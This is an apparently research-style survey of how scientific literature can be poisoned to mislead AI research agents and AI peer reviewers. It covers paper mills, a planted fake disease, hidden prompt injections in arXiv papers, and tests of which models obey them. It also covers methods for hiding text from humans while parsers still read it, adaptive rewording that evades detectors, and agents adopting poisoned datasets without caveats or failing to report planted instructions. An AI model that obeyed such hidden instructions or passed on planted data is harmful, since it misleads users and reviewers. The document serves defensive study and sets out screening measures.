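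Most buyers want career credit. In a survey of medical residents in southwest China that Richardson and colleagues cite, 46.7% said they had bought or sold papers, let others write papers for them or written papers for others. Sellers and some editors want money. According to *BuyTheBy*, a 2024 investigation found that one mill had offered an editor $3,000 for each paper accepted.

Neither the buyer nor the seller of a paper-mill paper has much reason to care what it concludes. A dull result on a popular subject may even suit them best, because it attracts less attention. Such papers can still affect decisions. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to one suspected mill, and reports that patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite them. The harm is unintended,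 and the papers' errors are unlikely to consistently favour one side of a question.

Someone may also publish misleading research to promote its conclusion. In 1969 an executive at the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson wrote in an internal memo that "doubt is our product". Evidence that smoking caused disease had already convinced much of the public, and the executive proposed to compete with it by creating a controversy. The company did not have to prove cigarettes safe, as long as people believed that scientists still disagreed.

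An industry can create doubt without inventing data, by funding and publicising only the studies that suit it. The memo was about public opinion, but creating doubt could also work on a research agent that summarises the literature. An agent that finds six studies reporting a danger and three reporting none may describe the evidence as mixed, and its user may then delay acting. In alignment research, a company could benefit if doubts about a safety test delayed a rule based on that test. Creating such doubt would probably take fewer false papers than establishing a false claim.

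### The invented disease bixonimania

In at least one case, researchers planted a false claim and tracked what happened to it. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how chatbots turn web text into answers. She invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly causes sore eyes and pink eyelids in people who look at screens too much. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts about it and put two papers on a preprint server, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

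The papers contained clues that any reader should have noticed. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explained that the lead author's name means "the Lying Loser" and that he worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. According to one methods section, the entire paper was made up. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the funders included the Sideshow Bob Foundation.

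By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at a medical institute in India then cited the preprints in an article that presented bixonimania as an emerging condition. The article appeared in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal owned by Springer Nature. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that the researchers had an AI tool compile their references and never opened the preprints. She also believes that the citation made chatbots more confident that the disease was real, which is plausible, but she describes no test of it.

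Cureus retracted the article in spring 2026 after an inquiry from the journal Nature, which published the story in April. The preprints had appeared two years earlier, and the server has taken both down. According to the newsletter aicentral, no check inside Cureus or the AI companies had caught the fabrication. A viral post in May claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania, but aicentral points out that this number is OpenAI's estimate of all the health questions ChatGPT receives in a day.

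The case is good evidence that a false preprint can get into a peer-reviewed article even when the preprint openly states that it is false. It is less clear how much the preprints influenced the chatbots, because Osmanovic Thunström did not run a control, such as asking the same chatbots about another invented disease that nothing had been written about. Chatbots sometimes describe things that do not exist, so a confident answer to a direct question about bixonimania may have little to do with the planted papers.

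Her questions about symptoms are more convincing, since a model is unlikely to come up with the word "bixonimania" without having read it. But the chatbots first proposed conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen. She gave no figure for how often this worked.

The experiment also differs from an attack on a research agent. An agent may read a whole preprint and find the sentence saying it is made up, which a real attacker would leave out. The invented name also made the task easy. Nobody else had written about bixonimania, so no genuine study could contradict the planted ones, whereas a false claim about sycophancy would have to compete with many real papers. However, some chatbots probably found the falsehood by searching the web, as research agents do. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around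 training data and did not expect the preprints to get into the models, but chatbots repeated the falsehood within months, which is quick for training.

### Average fraud and targeted fraud

Osmanovic Thunström's two preprints made up half of everything written about bixonimania, but they had no visible effect on the average rate of fraud in medicine. Anyone who wants to influence a particular answer can do the same with a few fake papers on a topic that little has been written about.

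Suppose that 2% of papers are fake and an agent reads 20 on some question. If the fakes are spread at random, the agent has a one-in-three chance of reading at least one, but less than a 1% chance of reading three or more. Fakes from unconnected mills would also seldom support the same conclusion. Now suppose that someone posts three false papers that all support the same conclusion on that question. If the agent reads them along with the other 20, they make up 13% of what it reads. On a new question with only two genuine papers, they would be the majority. Three more papers would not noticeably change any average on a server the size of arXiv.

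Methods for catching paper mills would probably also miss planted papers. These methods look for signs of mass production, such as repeated templates, shared images and advertised titles, and someone who carefully writes three papers doesn't have to leave any of these signs. Even a perfect count of mill papers would therefore be of little help in estimating the number of planted ones.

The two risks can be put into one formula. Let b be the ordinary rate of fraud, t the chance that someone has targeted the question, and s the share of the agent's sources that would then be false:

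expected false share = (1 − t) × b + t × s

If b is 2%, t is 5% and s is 50%, an average of 4.4% of the agent's evidence is false, more than double the ordinary rate. These values of t and s are invented for illustration. The risk is also uneven, because in 19 cases out of 20 only the ordinary 2% of the evidence is false, while in the remaining case half of it is.

Nobody has measured t for any question in alignment research, so an operator has to judge it from who would gain if the agent reached the wrong answer and how few papers it would take to mislead it. For a broad survey of training methods, the ordinary rate of 2% is probably good enough. But if a company's product depends on the validity of one benchmark that only four papers have examined, that rate is almost no help in deciding how far to trust them.

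## Screening papers for planted instructions

Some authors have already put instructions in their preprints for the AI systems that read them. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported hidden text in 17 arXiv papers that asked AI tools for good reviews. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan and KAIST in South Korea. The text was white on a white page or too small to notice. It targeted peer reviewers who give a manuscript to a chatbot and pass on its assessment.

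In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) searched arXiv for phrases typical of hidden prompts and found 18 papers containing them. Ten asked only for a positive review, three asked the AI to recommend acceptance, and two asked for both. The other three dictated an outline of the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin treats 18 as a minimum, because authors can include a prompt in the copy they send to a conference and delete it before posting the paper publicly. A search for known phrases also misses prompts that are worded differently.

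A Waseda professor who co-wrote one of the papers defended the hidden text as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The complaint had some basis, since Timothée Poisot, a biologist at the University of Montreal, had received a review that still contained a chatbot's introductory sentence.

Lin replies that a real trap would use a neutral or absurd instruction, such as a request to review a different paper, whereas these instructions all served the author's interests. This is convincing, and a request for praise would also make a poor trap because an enthusiastic review written by AI looks much like any other enthusiastic review. Lin is more cautious about motives, because the near-identical wording suggests that authors copied each other. Lin called the practice research misconduct in the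 first version of the article, but a "questionable research practice", a lesser offence, in the published version.

Several authors withdrew their papers. ICML, a major machine learning conference, compared hiding instructions in a paper to bribing a reviewer, which is misconduct even though reviewers aren't supposed to take bribes (quoted in Willison, 2025). ICLR, another large conference, classed hidden instructions as research misconduct in its 2026 rules.

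At least one journal has retracted a paper over hidden text. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University, searched a preprint for a single common word and found a tiny instruction inside a figure, in the same colour as the graph. The instruction did not appear in the journal's version. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the article after the authors confirmed that they had inserted the instruction, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). An agent that checked only the journal version would have missed the instruction, even though the preprint was more likely to turn up in a free search.

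All these authors wanted a good review, and none is known to have used hidden text to make an AI accept a false result. But someone trying to do that would use the same method, and arXiv's moderators did not stop these authors from using it.

### Conferences that plant instructions themselves

ICML's 2025 statement allowed hidden text for detecting AI-written reviews, and the 2026 organisers used this method. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how they put a hidden instruction in every submitted PDF, telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident, and a person checked every match.

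The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. ICML rejected 497 papers connected with these reviewers. The trap probably missed many other violations, since Agarwal and colleagues expected it to catch only reviewers who uploaded the PDF and pasted in the result. In a survey reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026), 22.5% of the responding reviewers under the no-AI rule admitted to using a language model. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 1%, because it counts people who chose to answer rather than reviews.

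NeurIPS, a third large conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 submissions. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for the conference, saw the hidden text when he converted a paper to a Word document. He told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026) that he at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors were cheating. He changed his mind when he found hidden text in a second paper. Anyone who screens papers could make the same mistake, so a planted instruction should not automatically count against the authors, at least when the copy has passed through a conference.

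### How a person and a parser see different documents

A PDF file contains commands for drawing a page. It stores each piece of text as character codes with a font, size, colour and position. A viewer draws the page, and a person sees only the result. A parser, the program that extracts text for a language model, often copies the codes without drawing the page, so it also copies text that is white, microscopic, outside the edge of the page or underneath an image. Web pages have the same weakness. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists nine ways to hide text in PDFs, web pages or both.

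Instructions hidden with altered fonts are probably the hardest to notice. A font specifies which shape to draw for each character code, so an altered font can display a copyright notice where the parser reads an instruction. The page looks normal, and a filter for white or tiny text won't catch the instruction.

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that ChatGPT, the parser PyMuPDF and the text-recognition service Mistral OCR all passed on white and tiny text from a PDF. Mistral OCR did not pass it on when Keuper supplied an image of the page, and neither did Google's Gemini website. However, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash could read their hidden text. The two studies may have used different versions of the service or hidden the text differently. Either way, operators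 cannot rely on a published list of safe tools. They can easily test their own by hiding a harmless sentence in a PDF in several ways and checking which copies reach the model. The test is worth repeating after every software update.

### How often models obey

Collu and colleagues tested whether the requests from the arXiv papers would have worked. They inserted the requests into two rejected ICLR papers and asked GPT-4o for reviews. The requests had no measurable effect, partly because GPT-4o gave the papers about 8 out of 10 even without them.

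Collu and colleagues then wrote stronger instructions that looked like extra preferences from the reviewer and imitated the formatting that marks a user's message. Across 26 rejected papers and four different requests for a review, the most effective one raised the average score GPT-4o gave from 7.9 to 9.8. Another made it replace some letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones in 78% of reviews. When they repeated this attack on two papers without the imitation formatting, its success rate fell from over 90% to 5% or less. This fits Ye and colleagues' earlier finding that models identify the speaker largely by how the text sounds.

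Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, got a different result when they copied four of the arXiv requests into 100 ICLR submissions. Each of the three models they tested was vulnerable to at least one request. The simplest request barely changed GPT-5's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, while a longer one raised DeepSeek-Chat's scores close to the maximum. The arXiv requests may therefore have influenced some reviews, depending on which chatbot the reviewer used.

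In Keuper's experiment, adding a short note in favour of the paper made GPT-5 mini accept every one of 1,000 ICLR papers, compared with 54% without the note. A note against the paper reduced acceptance to zero. These figures exaggerate the danger, though, because Keuper put the note at the start of the user's message, immediately before the paper, where a model could reasonably have taken it for something the user wrote.

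Two studies tested newer models. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues ran about 40,000 grading trials for *This is an Excellent Paper* (2026), a Wharton School technical report. They placed a short or long demand for full marks at the beginning, middle or end of 72 student essays and 72 research papers. Li, Xiong and colleagues, in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), used an altered font to hide one instruction in 898 conference papers and had 12 models review them.

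| Model | Study | Effect of the planted text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Collu and colleagues | Average score rose from 7.9 to 9.8 out of 10 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Zhou and colleagues | Rose from 7.1 to 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Zhou and colleagues | Rose from 7.0 to 8.9 |
| GPT-5 | Zhou and colleagues | Rose from 5.7 to 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | Wanjura and colleagues | Rose by nearly 2 points out of 10 |
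| Gemini 3 Pro | Wanjura and colleagues | Rose by over 1 point when a long demand came early or midway in a research paper, otherwise little change |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Wanjura and colleagues | No meaningful change |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Li and colleagues | Score rose for 74–79% of papers first rated below 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Li and colleagues | Score rose for 7–13% of such papers |
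| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Li and colleagues | Score rose for 9–13% of such papers |

For Collu and Zhou, the table gives the most effective fixed instruction for each model. Some of the increases for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 may be due to chance, since a model can score the same paper differently on a second attempt.

The leading models clearly became better at resisting crude demands between 2025 and 2026. A recent release date doesn't guarantee resistance, though, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from May 2026, was about as easy to manipulate as Gemini 2.5 Flash from a year earlier. Size isn't a reliable guide either, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model and mostly resisted. These differences matter for pipelines that give the reading to a cheaper model, as Chen and colleagues did with their librarians. None of these studies tested the librarians' model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an operator would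 have to test it.

A model that resists crude demands may still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Zhou and colleagues had a model rewrite the planted text up to three times based on the resulting score. This raised DeepSeek-Chat's average score to 10.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 9.8, although GPT-5's stayed at 7.0. Wanjura and colleagues tried only simple text and warn that more sophisticated attacks may do better.

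Models may be more likely to follow planted instructions that look harmless. When Agarwal and colleagues tested their trap shortly before the ICML 2026 submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction to include two phrases more than 80% of the time. The leading models in the Wharton study mostly ignored demands for full marks, probably because those demands conflicted with grading fairly, while including two phrases doesn't conflict with a model's task. A research agent could do real damage by following an instruction that looks equally harmless, such as to mention a particular paper or measure results with a particular benchmark. Grading experiments may therefore underestimate the risk to a literature review.

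Models also seldom report the planted instructions they find. In the Wharton study, the leading models mentioned a planted instruction in 1.4% of trials. Claude Opus 4.5, which almost always resisted the instructions, mentioned them in 0.1%, and GPT-4o mini never did. Operators therefore can't take an agent's silence as evidence that the papers it read were clean, and they need a separate screen. It should cover the whole document, because Gemini 3 Pro responded most to text at the beginning or in the middle, while Li and colleagues had the most success with Gemini 3 Flash when they put the text at the end.

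### Removing what a person cannot see

The first step is to compare the text from the parser with the text visible on the page. Murray's tool PhantomLint looks for passages that resemble a list of typical planted phrases, makes an image of the part of the page where each passage should appear, and converts the image to text with optical character recognition (OCR). If the suspicious words are missing from the OCR result, the tool reports them as hidden.

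The method works for any way of hiding text, including altered fonts. PhantomLint caught the planted text in all 26 of Murray's test documents, which covered all nine techniques. On a collection of 3,402 real and test documents, it raised a false alarm for about one in a thousand. Most alarms would still be false if planted text is rare. If one paper in 10,000 contained some, screening 10,000 papers would produce about nine false alarms and one real one. A person can check ten alarms in a few minutes, but a pipeline that automatically discarded every flagged paper would mostly discard papers without planted text.

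PhantomLint is more vulnerable to changes of wording than to new ways of hiding text. To save time, it runs OCR only on passages that resemble the phrases on its list, and Murray's test documents used simple, familiar phrases. An attacker who knows about the list can write an instruction that doesn't resemble them, and this may make the instruction only a little less effective. When Collu and colleagues disguised one of their instructions against keyword searches, by splitting words or swapping in look-alike letters, GPT-4o still obeyed it 79% of the time, compared with 93% before.

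A safer method skips the list and compares every page in full. This takes more computing time, and it produces many small mismatches because OCR often misreads equations and tables. An operator could ignore differences of a word or two and check only whole phrases that appear in just one version of the text. Lin recommends running such comparisons when authors submit a paper, which would save every later reader the work.

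Once the screen finds hidden text, the pipeline has to remove it. Deleting the flagged passages takes little compute but works only if the screen found them all. A more thorough method is to discard the parser's text and give the reading model only what OCR recovers from the page image. The model then never receives white text, text off the page or text under a picture.

The drawback of OCR, as Collu and colleagues point out, is that it makes mistakes and loses material that matters in a scientific paper. A misread decimal point in a table of results would give the agent a false number even if no one had tampered with the paper. One compromise is to take the prose from OCR but accept a number only if the parser and OCR agree on it. A person or another tool can resolve the disagreements.

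Conference organisers also hide instructions in papers, and they want theirs to survive stripping. *IntraGuard* (2026) looks for ways to build such instructions into the internal structure of a PDF, because simpler ones are easy to remove. Attackers could use the same methods, but OCR should still leave out the hidden text as long as it makes no mark on the page.

Attackers can also make text faint instead of invisible. Murray found that OCR software could read nearly white letters that people would miss on a white background, so PhantomLint blurs pale areas before reading them. A pipeline that relies on OCR for its text needs a similar precaution.

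A simpler way to get round both steps is to leave the instruction visible. An author who wants to fool a peer reviewer has to hide it, because the reviewer may look at the page, but the user of a research agent looks at very few of the pages the agent reads. An instruction in ordinary black type on page 40 of an appendix would pass the comparison and would not be stripped out, so the remaining steps have to deal with visible instructions.

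### Limiting what the remaining text can do

The pipeline can mark outside text as data, a technique known as spotlighting. For instance, it can put a special symbol between the words of a fetched paper and tell the model never to follow instructions in text marked that way. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) reports that the researchers who introduced spotlighting used it to cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%. It adds only some extra tokens to each document, so there is little reason not to use it.

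The 2% figure comes from attacks that were not designed to get around the marking. The inventors of spotlighting noted that an attacker who knows a fixed marking can imitate it. A new random marking for each document would prevent simple imitation, but the model could still ignore the marking, as it can any label.

Zhou and colleagues told the reviewing model, DeepSeek-Chat, to search each paper for manipulation before scoring it. It caught 99 of 100 planted instructions, and its average score fell from 10.0 to 7.3, close to the 7.1 it gave clean papers. But 25 papers still scored at least 1.5 points too high, and 17 scored at least 1.5 points too low. The low scores suggest that a model told to look for manipulation may underrate a paper that contains it. An agent doing a literature review could then ignore a sound result.

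Then Zhou and colleagues told the attacking model that the reviewer had a detector and asked it to avoid detection. The detector caught only 24 of 100, and the average score rose to 8.1. The attacker didn't need repeated attempts or details of how the detector worked. Markings and warnings are worth having because most of the planted text found so far has been crude, but they won't stop someone who prepares for them.

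It is safer to assume that some planted instructions will succeed and to limit what the affected model can do. The model that reads outside documents should have no tools, so that it cannot send messages, run code, edit files or open links, and no access to passwords, unpublished results or hidden test answers. Separate software fetches the paper and gives the model the text, and the model returns an answer. Murray found web pages with hidden instructions to delete all data or to send the model's current contents to an outside address. A model without tools can't do either, even if it tries to follow the instructions.

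This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so clever wording doesn't weaken it. It does make the system slower and less flexible, because the reader can't follow up an interesting reference by itself and has to propose it to another part of the system, which must check the proposal. Opening each paper in a fresh session also prevents one paper from influencing how the model reads the next, but a later step then has to compare them. In the August 2026 harness of Chen and colleagues, the AARs that searched the web also wrote code and trained models. Giving the reading to separate models without tools would be the most valuable change to a system like that.

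A reading model without tools can still pass on bad advice, so the next step is to restrict its output to a form with fields the operator defines, such as the method, the model tested, the sample size, the benchmark and the result. Ordinary software checks the type and length of each entry and rejects anything that doesn't match. A planted instruction can then reach the planning agent only if it fits in a field that accepts free text.

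Keuper's study shows the limits of this. The models had to fill in a fixed form, and the planted text most strongly manipulated the models that filled it in correctly. Their forms were valid but contained the wrong scores. The models that seemed unaffected were mainly those that often broke the form's rules.

The form should therefore ask for facts that can be checked automatically against the OCR text, such as sample size, and leave out judgments such as the paper's importance. Chen and colleagues print a survey entry that includes a rating of the method's relevance, which a planted instruction could inflate. Another model could work out the rating from the extracted facts without seeing the paper. Specific questions may also help. In an informal test, Lin found that hidden requests for praise had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

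Extracts often leave out important information, such as a caveat in a footnote or an odd feature of a graph. Methods are especially hard to fit into a form because an agent reproducing one needs a description of the steps, so the form probably has to include a free-text field. The operator can keep this field short, have a second model check it against the paper, and let only the agent that implements the method read it. An attacker who knows the form can still target the field, so a human reviewer's time is best used there.

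The last step is to log what the screen removed. Each entry should include the removed text, an image of the page, the file's source, the date and a copy of the file, since authors can later replace a preprint with a clean version. The log lets the operator find every conclusion that drew on a suspicious paper and notice when the same text turns up in several places, though it doesn't stop attacks. Keeping it takes some storage and some of a person's time. Agents should not read the log as ordinary text, because it is a collection of planted instructions.

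The log should record that a paper contained hidden text without attributing it to anyone. If the authors added it, that is a reason to doubt their honesty, but fairly weak evidence that their results are false. The authors Nikkei caught may have done sound research and hidden the text to get a better review.

None of these six steps detects false content that contains no instructions, such as invented data or the reworded abstracts that raised AI reviewers' scores in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026).

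### Papers that quote attacks

Alignment agents have to read papers about planted instructions, and these papers are full of examples of such instructions. Obedience to planted instructions was one of the ten behaviours in the study by Chen and colleagues, so its librarians had to survey this literature. A filter that discards every document containing a suspicious phrase would remove much of the best work on the subject, and the agents might then conclude that hardly anyone had studied it.

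Murray argues that detectors which look only at the text can't avoid this problem, since a quoted instruction and a hidden one are the same string of words. The length of papers makes it worse. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) notes that a standard text classifier can read only 512 tokens at a time, far less than a paper. A paper of 15,000 tokens makes about 30 pieces, and if the classifier wrongly flags 1% of pieces, the chance of at least one false alarm is

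1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

The 1% figure is an assumption, but even a fairly accurate detector would flag a large share of harmless papers this way, not counting those that quote attacks.

Comparing the page with the parser's text solves most of the problem. An example printed in a table appears in both, so the paper passes. Some security papers will still raise an alarm because they demonstrate the trick they describe. Collu and colleagues, for example, printed a sentence with Cyrillic letters in one of their figures and invited readers to search for it. A person should review these cases before the pipeline deletes anything.

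A quoted instruction can still affect the model that reads it. The model may miss that the quotation marks signal an example, and an attacker could present a real instruction as an example in what looks like a security paper. Screening should therefore never be less strict for security papers. The reading model should have no tools here either, and its extract can replace each quoted attack with a short description of its type and length. An agent reviewing defences normally needs to know how an attack worked and how often it succeeded. It rarely needs the exact words, and a person can fetch them from the stored copy when it does.

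## Checking whether results and data are fabricated

A preprint can report an experiment that never took place without containing any planted instructions, so removing such instructions doesn't help against it. A reading model without tools will copy the invented result into the right field of its form, and checking the form against the page image will only confirm that the result appears on the page.

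Catching a fabricated result requires comparing it with something the forger did not control or forgot to adjust, such as the code, the run records or other data on the same question. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that reading the paper more carefully, without such a comparison, helps little.

### Fabricated papers and AI reviewers

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, had GPT-5 write AI papers without running any experiments. For each paper, GPT-5 took one of 25 topics, made up results, graphed them and wrote a full text with citations. The researchers also told it to use one of five ways to make the paper more persuasive, or all five together, and produced about 100 papers for each of these six set-ups.

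Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers. To set a realistic acceptance threshold, Jiang and colleagues had the same models review 200 real submissions to the 2025 ICLR conference. A threshold of 7 for the average score came closest to reproducing the conference's 32% acceptance rate. The researchers also used a lower threshold of 6.67, because real submissions that scored at least that high had at least a 50% chance of being accepted by the human reviewers.

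| Strategy | Accepted, bar of 7 | Accepted, bar of 6.67 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary gains over the best competing method | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Flattering comparisons, no error margins in the main table | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Precise-looking statistics and promises of code to come | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished writing and layout | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
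| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

At the stricter acceptance threshold, even papers using the least successful strategy were accepted as often as real submissions, and papers reporting extraordinary gains were accepted at twice that rate. The reviewers favored very large improvements, which should have made them more suspicious.

Nearly all of the reviewers' integrity concerns came from o3. When o3 raised a concern, it still gave the paper an accepting score in 26 to 52% of cases, depending on the strategy. In three of the six set-ups, o4-mini gave an accepting score to every paper it had raised concerns about, though there were only a handful of these.

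A pipeline that records only the reviewer's score would lose these warnings. Jiang and colleagues recommend that conferences accept a flagged paper only if a senior reviewer overrules the flag, which is sensible if the flags are reasonably accurate. To test their accuracy, they mixed 50 fabricated papers with 50 real submissions and asked each AI reviewer to include a verdict on fabrication in its review. o3's verdicts were right 67% of the time, and those of the other two models were no better than chance. When asked only to check for fabrication, without writing a review, o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers but also 84% of the real ones.

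Even o3's better result would be hard to use, because o3 wrongly flagged 45% of the real papers while catching 82% of the fabricated ones. If 20 papers in 1,000 were fabricated, it would flag about 16 of those and about 440 genuine papers. Asking for a verdict also raised the acceptance rate across the whole set from 28% to 44%. Some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved, since half the set was genuine, but the request did not make the reviewers stricter.

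Newer models have replaced all three reviewers and would probably notice more. But in the test Jiang and colleagues designed, they would still see only the paper and be unable to search the literature or run code. Even a very good reader may find nothing wrong in the text of a fabricated paper that is internally consistent.

### Fabricated data and research agents

An agent that distrusts a paper's results can analyse the data itself, but the data may be false too. Gyevnár and colleagues planted false versions of public datasets for agents to find, an attack they call indirect data poisoning. Their five topics were discrimination in hiring, immigration and fertility in Europe, people's motivation after using generative AI, race and traffic stops in Philadelphia, and the safety of self-driving cars.

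For each topic, the researchers made two false versions of a real dataset, one to contradict what the real data show and one to exaggerate it. The real hiring dataset lists studies, up to 2021, of how often employers call back applicants from majority and minority groups. It shows no significant change in the gap between the groups in recent years. The researchers added invented studies from later years, in which the gap grew in one version and shrank in the other. Each false dataset came with a README file that described the data in the attacker's favour.

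One author made the false data, and another independently wrote the research requests. None of the requests pointed to a dataset. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agent worked on both versions of every topic five times with each of three wordings of the request, for a total of 450 runs.

The agents downloaded the false dataset in 84.22% of runs. The attack fully succeeded in 49.56%, meaning false statistics or conclusions appeared in the write-up without any caveat. In another 9.78%, they appeared with a caveat or some suspicion. The two versions had similar success rates (58% and 60%, counting partial successes), so an attacker could apparently choose the direction of the false conclusion.

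Agents flagged a problem with the dataset in 27 of the 450 runs (6.0%). In 23 of these they attributed it to a mistake in method or reporting, and in only four did they suspect manipulation. For example, some agents noticed that the README for the fertility data made unsupported causal claims, but they discussed correlation and causation and did not ask why anyone had written the claims.

The attack fully succeeded least often against Codex, in 31.3% of runs, compared with 55.3% for Claude and 62.0% for Gemini. Codex also flagged problems most often, in 11.3% of runs, compared with 4.7% for Claude and 2.0% for Gemini. The rate of full success varied about as much by topic, from 35.6% on self-driving cars to 68.9% on motivation and generative AI. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that agents have weaker priors about newer research questions, so a false answer conflicts less with those priors.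 If so, alignment research is especially vulnerable, because many of its questions are only a few years old.

A more critical request, which asked the agent to weigh competing theories and look for bias, cut the share of runs with a false conclusion from 61% to 27%. It did not reliably raise detection, and the drop came mostly from agents not using the dataset for other reasons. Some never found it because the longer request led them to search differently, and others set it aside as statistically unsuitable for the question. An attacker whose dataset happened to suit the request would not have faced that obstacle.

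Finding the genuine data did not always help either, because agents that had both datasets sometimes questioned the methods of the genuine one and accepted the false one. The README for the false dataset on motivation criticised the original study and listed invented improvements, and agents adopted such criticism. Some agents also credited false datasets with credentials that the forger had not claimed. One said that a false dataset was preregistered, meaning that the study's plan was publicly recorded before the data came in. Another wrote that a peer-reviewed paper on the original dataset also cited the false one. Gyevnár and colleagues don't say how many such cases there were, so they may be rare.

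### A provenance audit in five checks

In a further 450 runs, Gyevnár and colleagues tested two defences that need only a change to the agent's instructions. They used the shortest and most vulnerable wording of the request throughout, and gave 150 runs to each of three conditions. One had no defence. Another told the agent to act as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. The third added a provenance audit to that persona, with five checks that the agent runs separately and then combines into a risk rating:

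1. Find papers that use the dataset. The agent looks for at least one credible publication that cites it. It should make sure that the publication cites this copy and not the original, given the confusion in the earlier runs.
2. Look at signs of use, such as stars, downloads and citations. These are easy to inflate, since three of the four platforms in the study count downloads by the dataset's own owner.
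3. Look for statistical anomalies. The agent calculates simple figures such as the range, mean and median of each column, and looks for impossible values or suspiciously even distributions.
4. Compare the dataset with others on the same or a closely related subject, checking whether the scale, the distributions and the columns agree.
5. Ask whether someone may have deliberately altered the data to bias a result.

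| Share of 150 runs in which | No defence | Scientist persona | Persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent used the false dataset | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| the attack succeeded at least partly | 77.33% | 55.33% | 8.67% |
| the agent flagged the dataset | 8.0% | 30.67% | 77.33% |

Full success fell to 16.67% with the persona and 0.0% with the audit. Zero successes in 150 runs do not prove the true rate is zero, and the scoring favored the audit. A single caveat turned a full success into a partial one, and a run counted as no success if the agent identified the poisoning, even if it had used the data. Agents still used the false dataset in 40% of audited runs. The 8.67% figure is safer to plan with for a user who reads only the conclusions.

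Even so, this is a large effect for a page of instructions. The persona led agents to question the data but gave no instructions for what to do about it, and half of their flags attributed the problem to honest error. With the audit, agents identified the dataset as poisoned in 58.67% of runs. They advised against a legitimate dataset in only three cases, a false-positive rate of 2.0%, and all three involved real statistical oddities.

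Different agents also caught different cases. If an operator had run all three agents with the audit and acted whenever at least one flagged a problem, detection would have risen by nearly 19 percentage points, to 96%. Running all three triples the cost and would probably increase false alarms, but it may be worth it for a dataset that supports a major conclusion.

Gyevnár and colleagues used a regression to see which checks best predicted a high-risk rating. They report odds ratios, the factors by which the odds of that rating change when a check's score worsens by one step. The comparison with other datasets had the largest ratio, about 648, followed by anomalies at 145, papers at 33 and signs of use at 30. The explicit question about manipulation was not the best predictor, but the researchers think it may have prepared agents to consider manipulation at all.

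This ranking is weaker evidence than it appears from the size of the numbers, because the agent based its rating on the same checks. The regression therefore shows which checks the agent took most seriously. Measuring each check's own contribution to catching false datasets would require repeating the runs with one check removed at a time. It is still plausible that comparison with other sources matters most, because a forger can tidy up a single file more easily than every other source on the subject.

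### How well the audit would work elsewhere

All five datasets were tables about social questions. Many such questions lack a scientific consensus, which may make agents more likely to accept a new answer. Tables are also easy for an agent to audit, because it can quickly calculate an average or spot an impossible age. A dataset for training a model against sycophancy consists mostly of conversations. Auditing it would mean looking for repeated templates, wrong labels or an odd mix of topics, and the study does not show whether agents are good at finding those.

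The researchers also wrote a search tool for the agents and told them to use it before searching the open web. Gyevnár and colleagues think this hardly affected retrieval, since the tool returned many datasets and the agents chose among them. They also confirmed in spot checks that agents look for datasets without the instruction. But agents searching the open web may not find one new and obscure file, so 84% is probably too high for an ordinary search. The tool matters less for what happened after retrieval. Of about 379 runs that downloaded the false dataset, 223 (59%) ended in full success.

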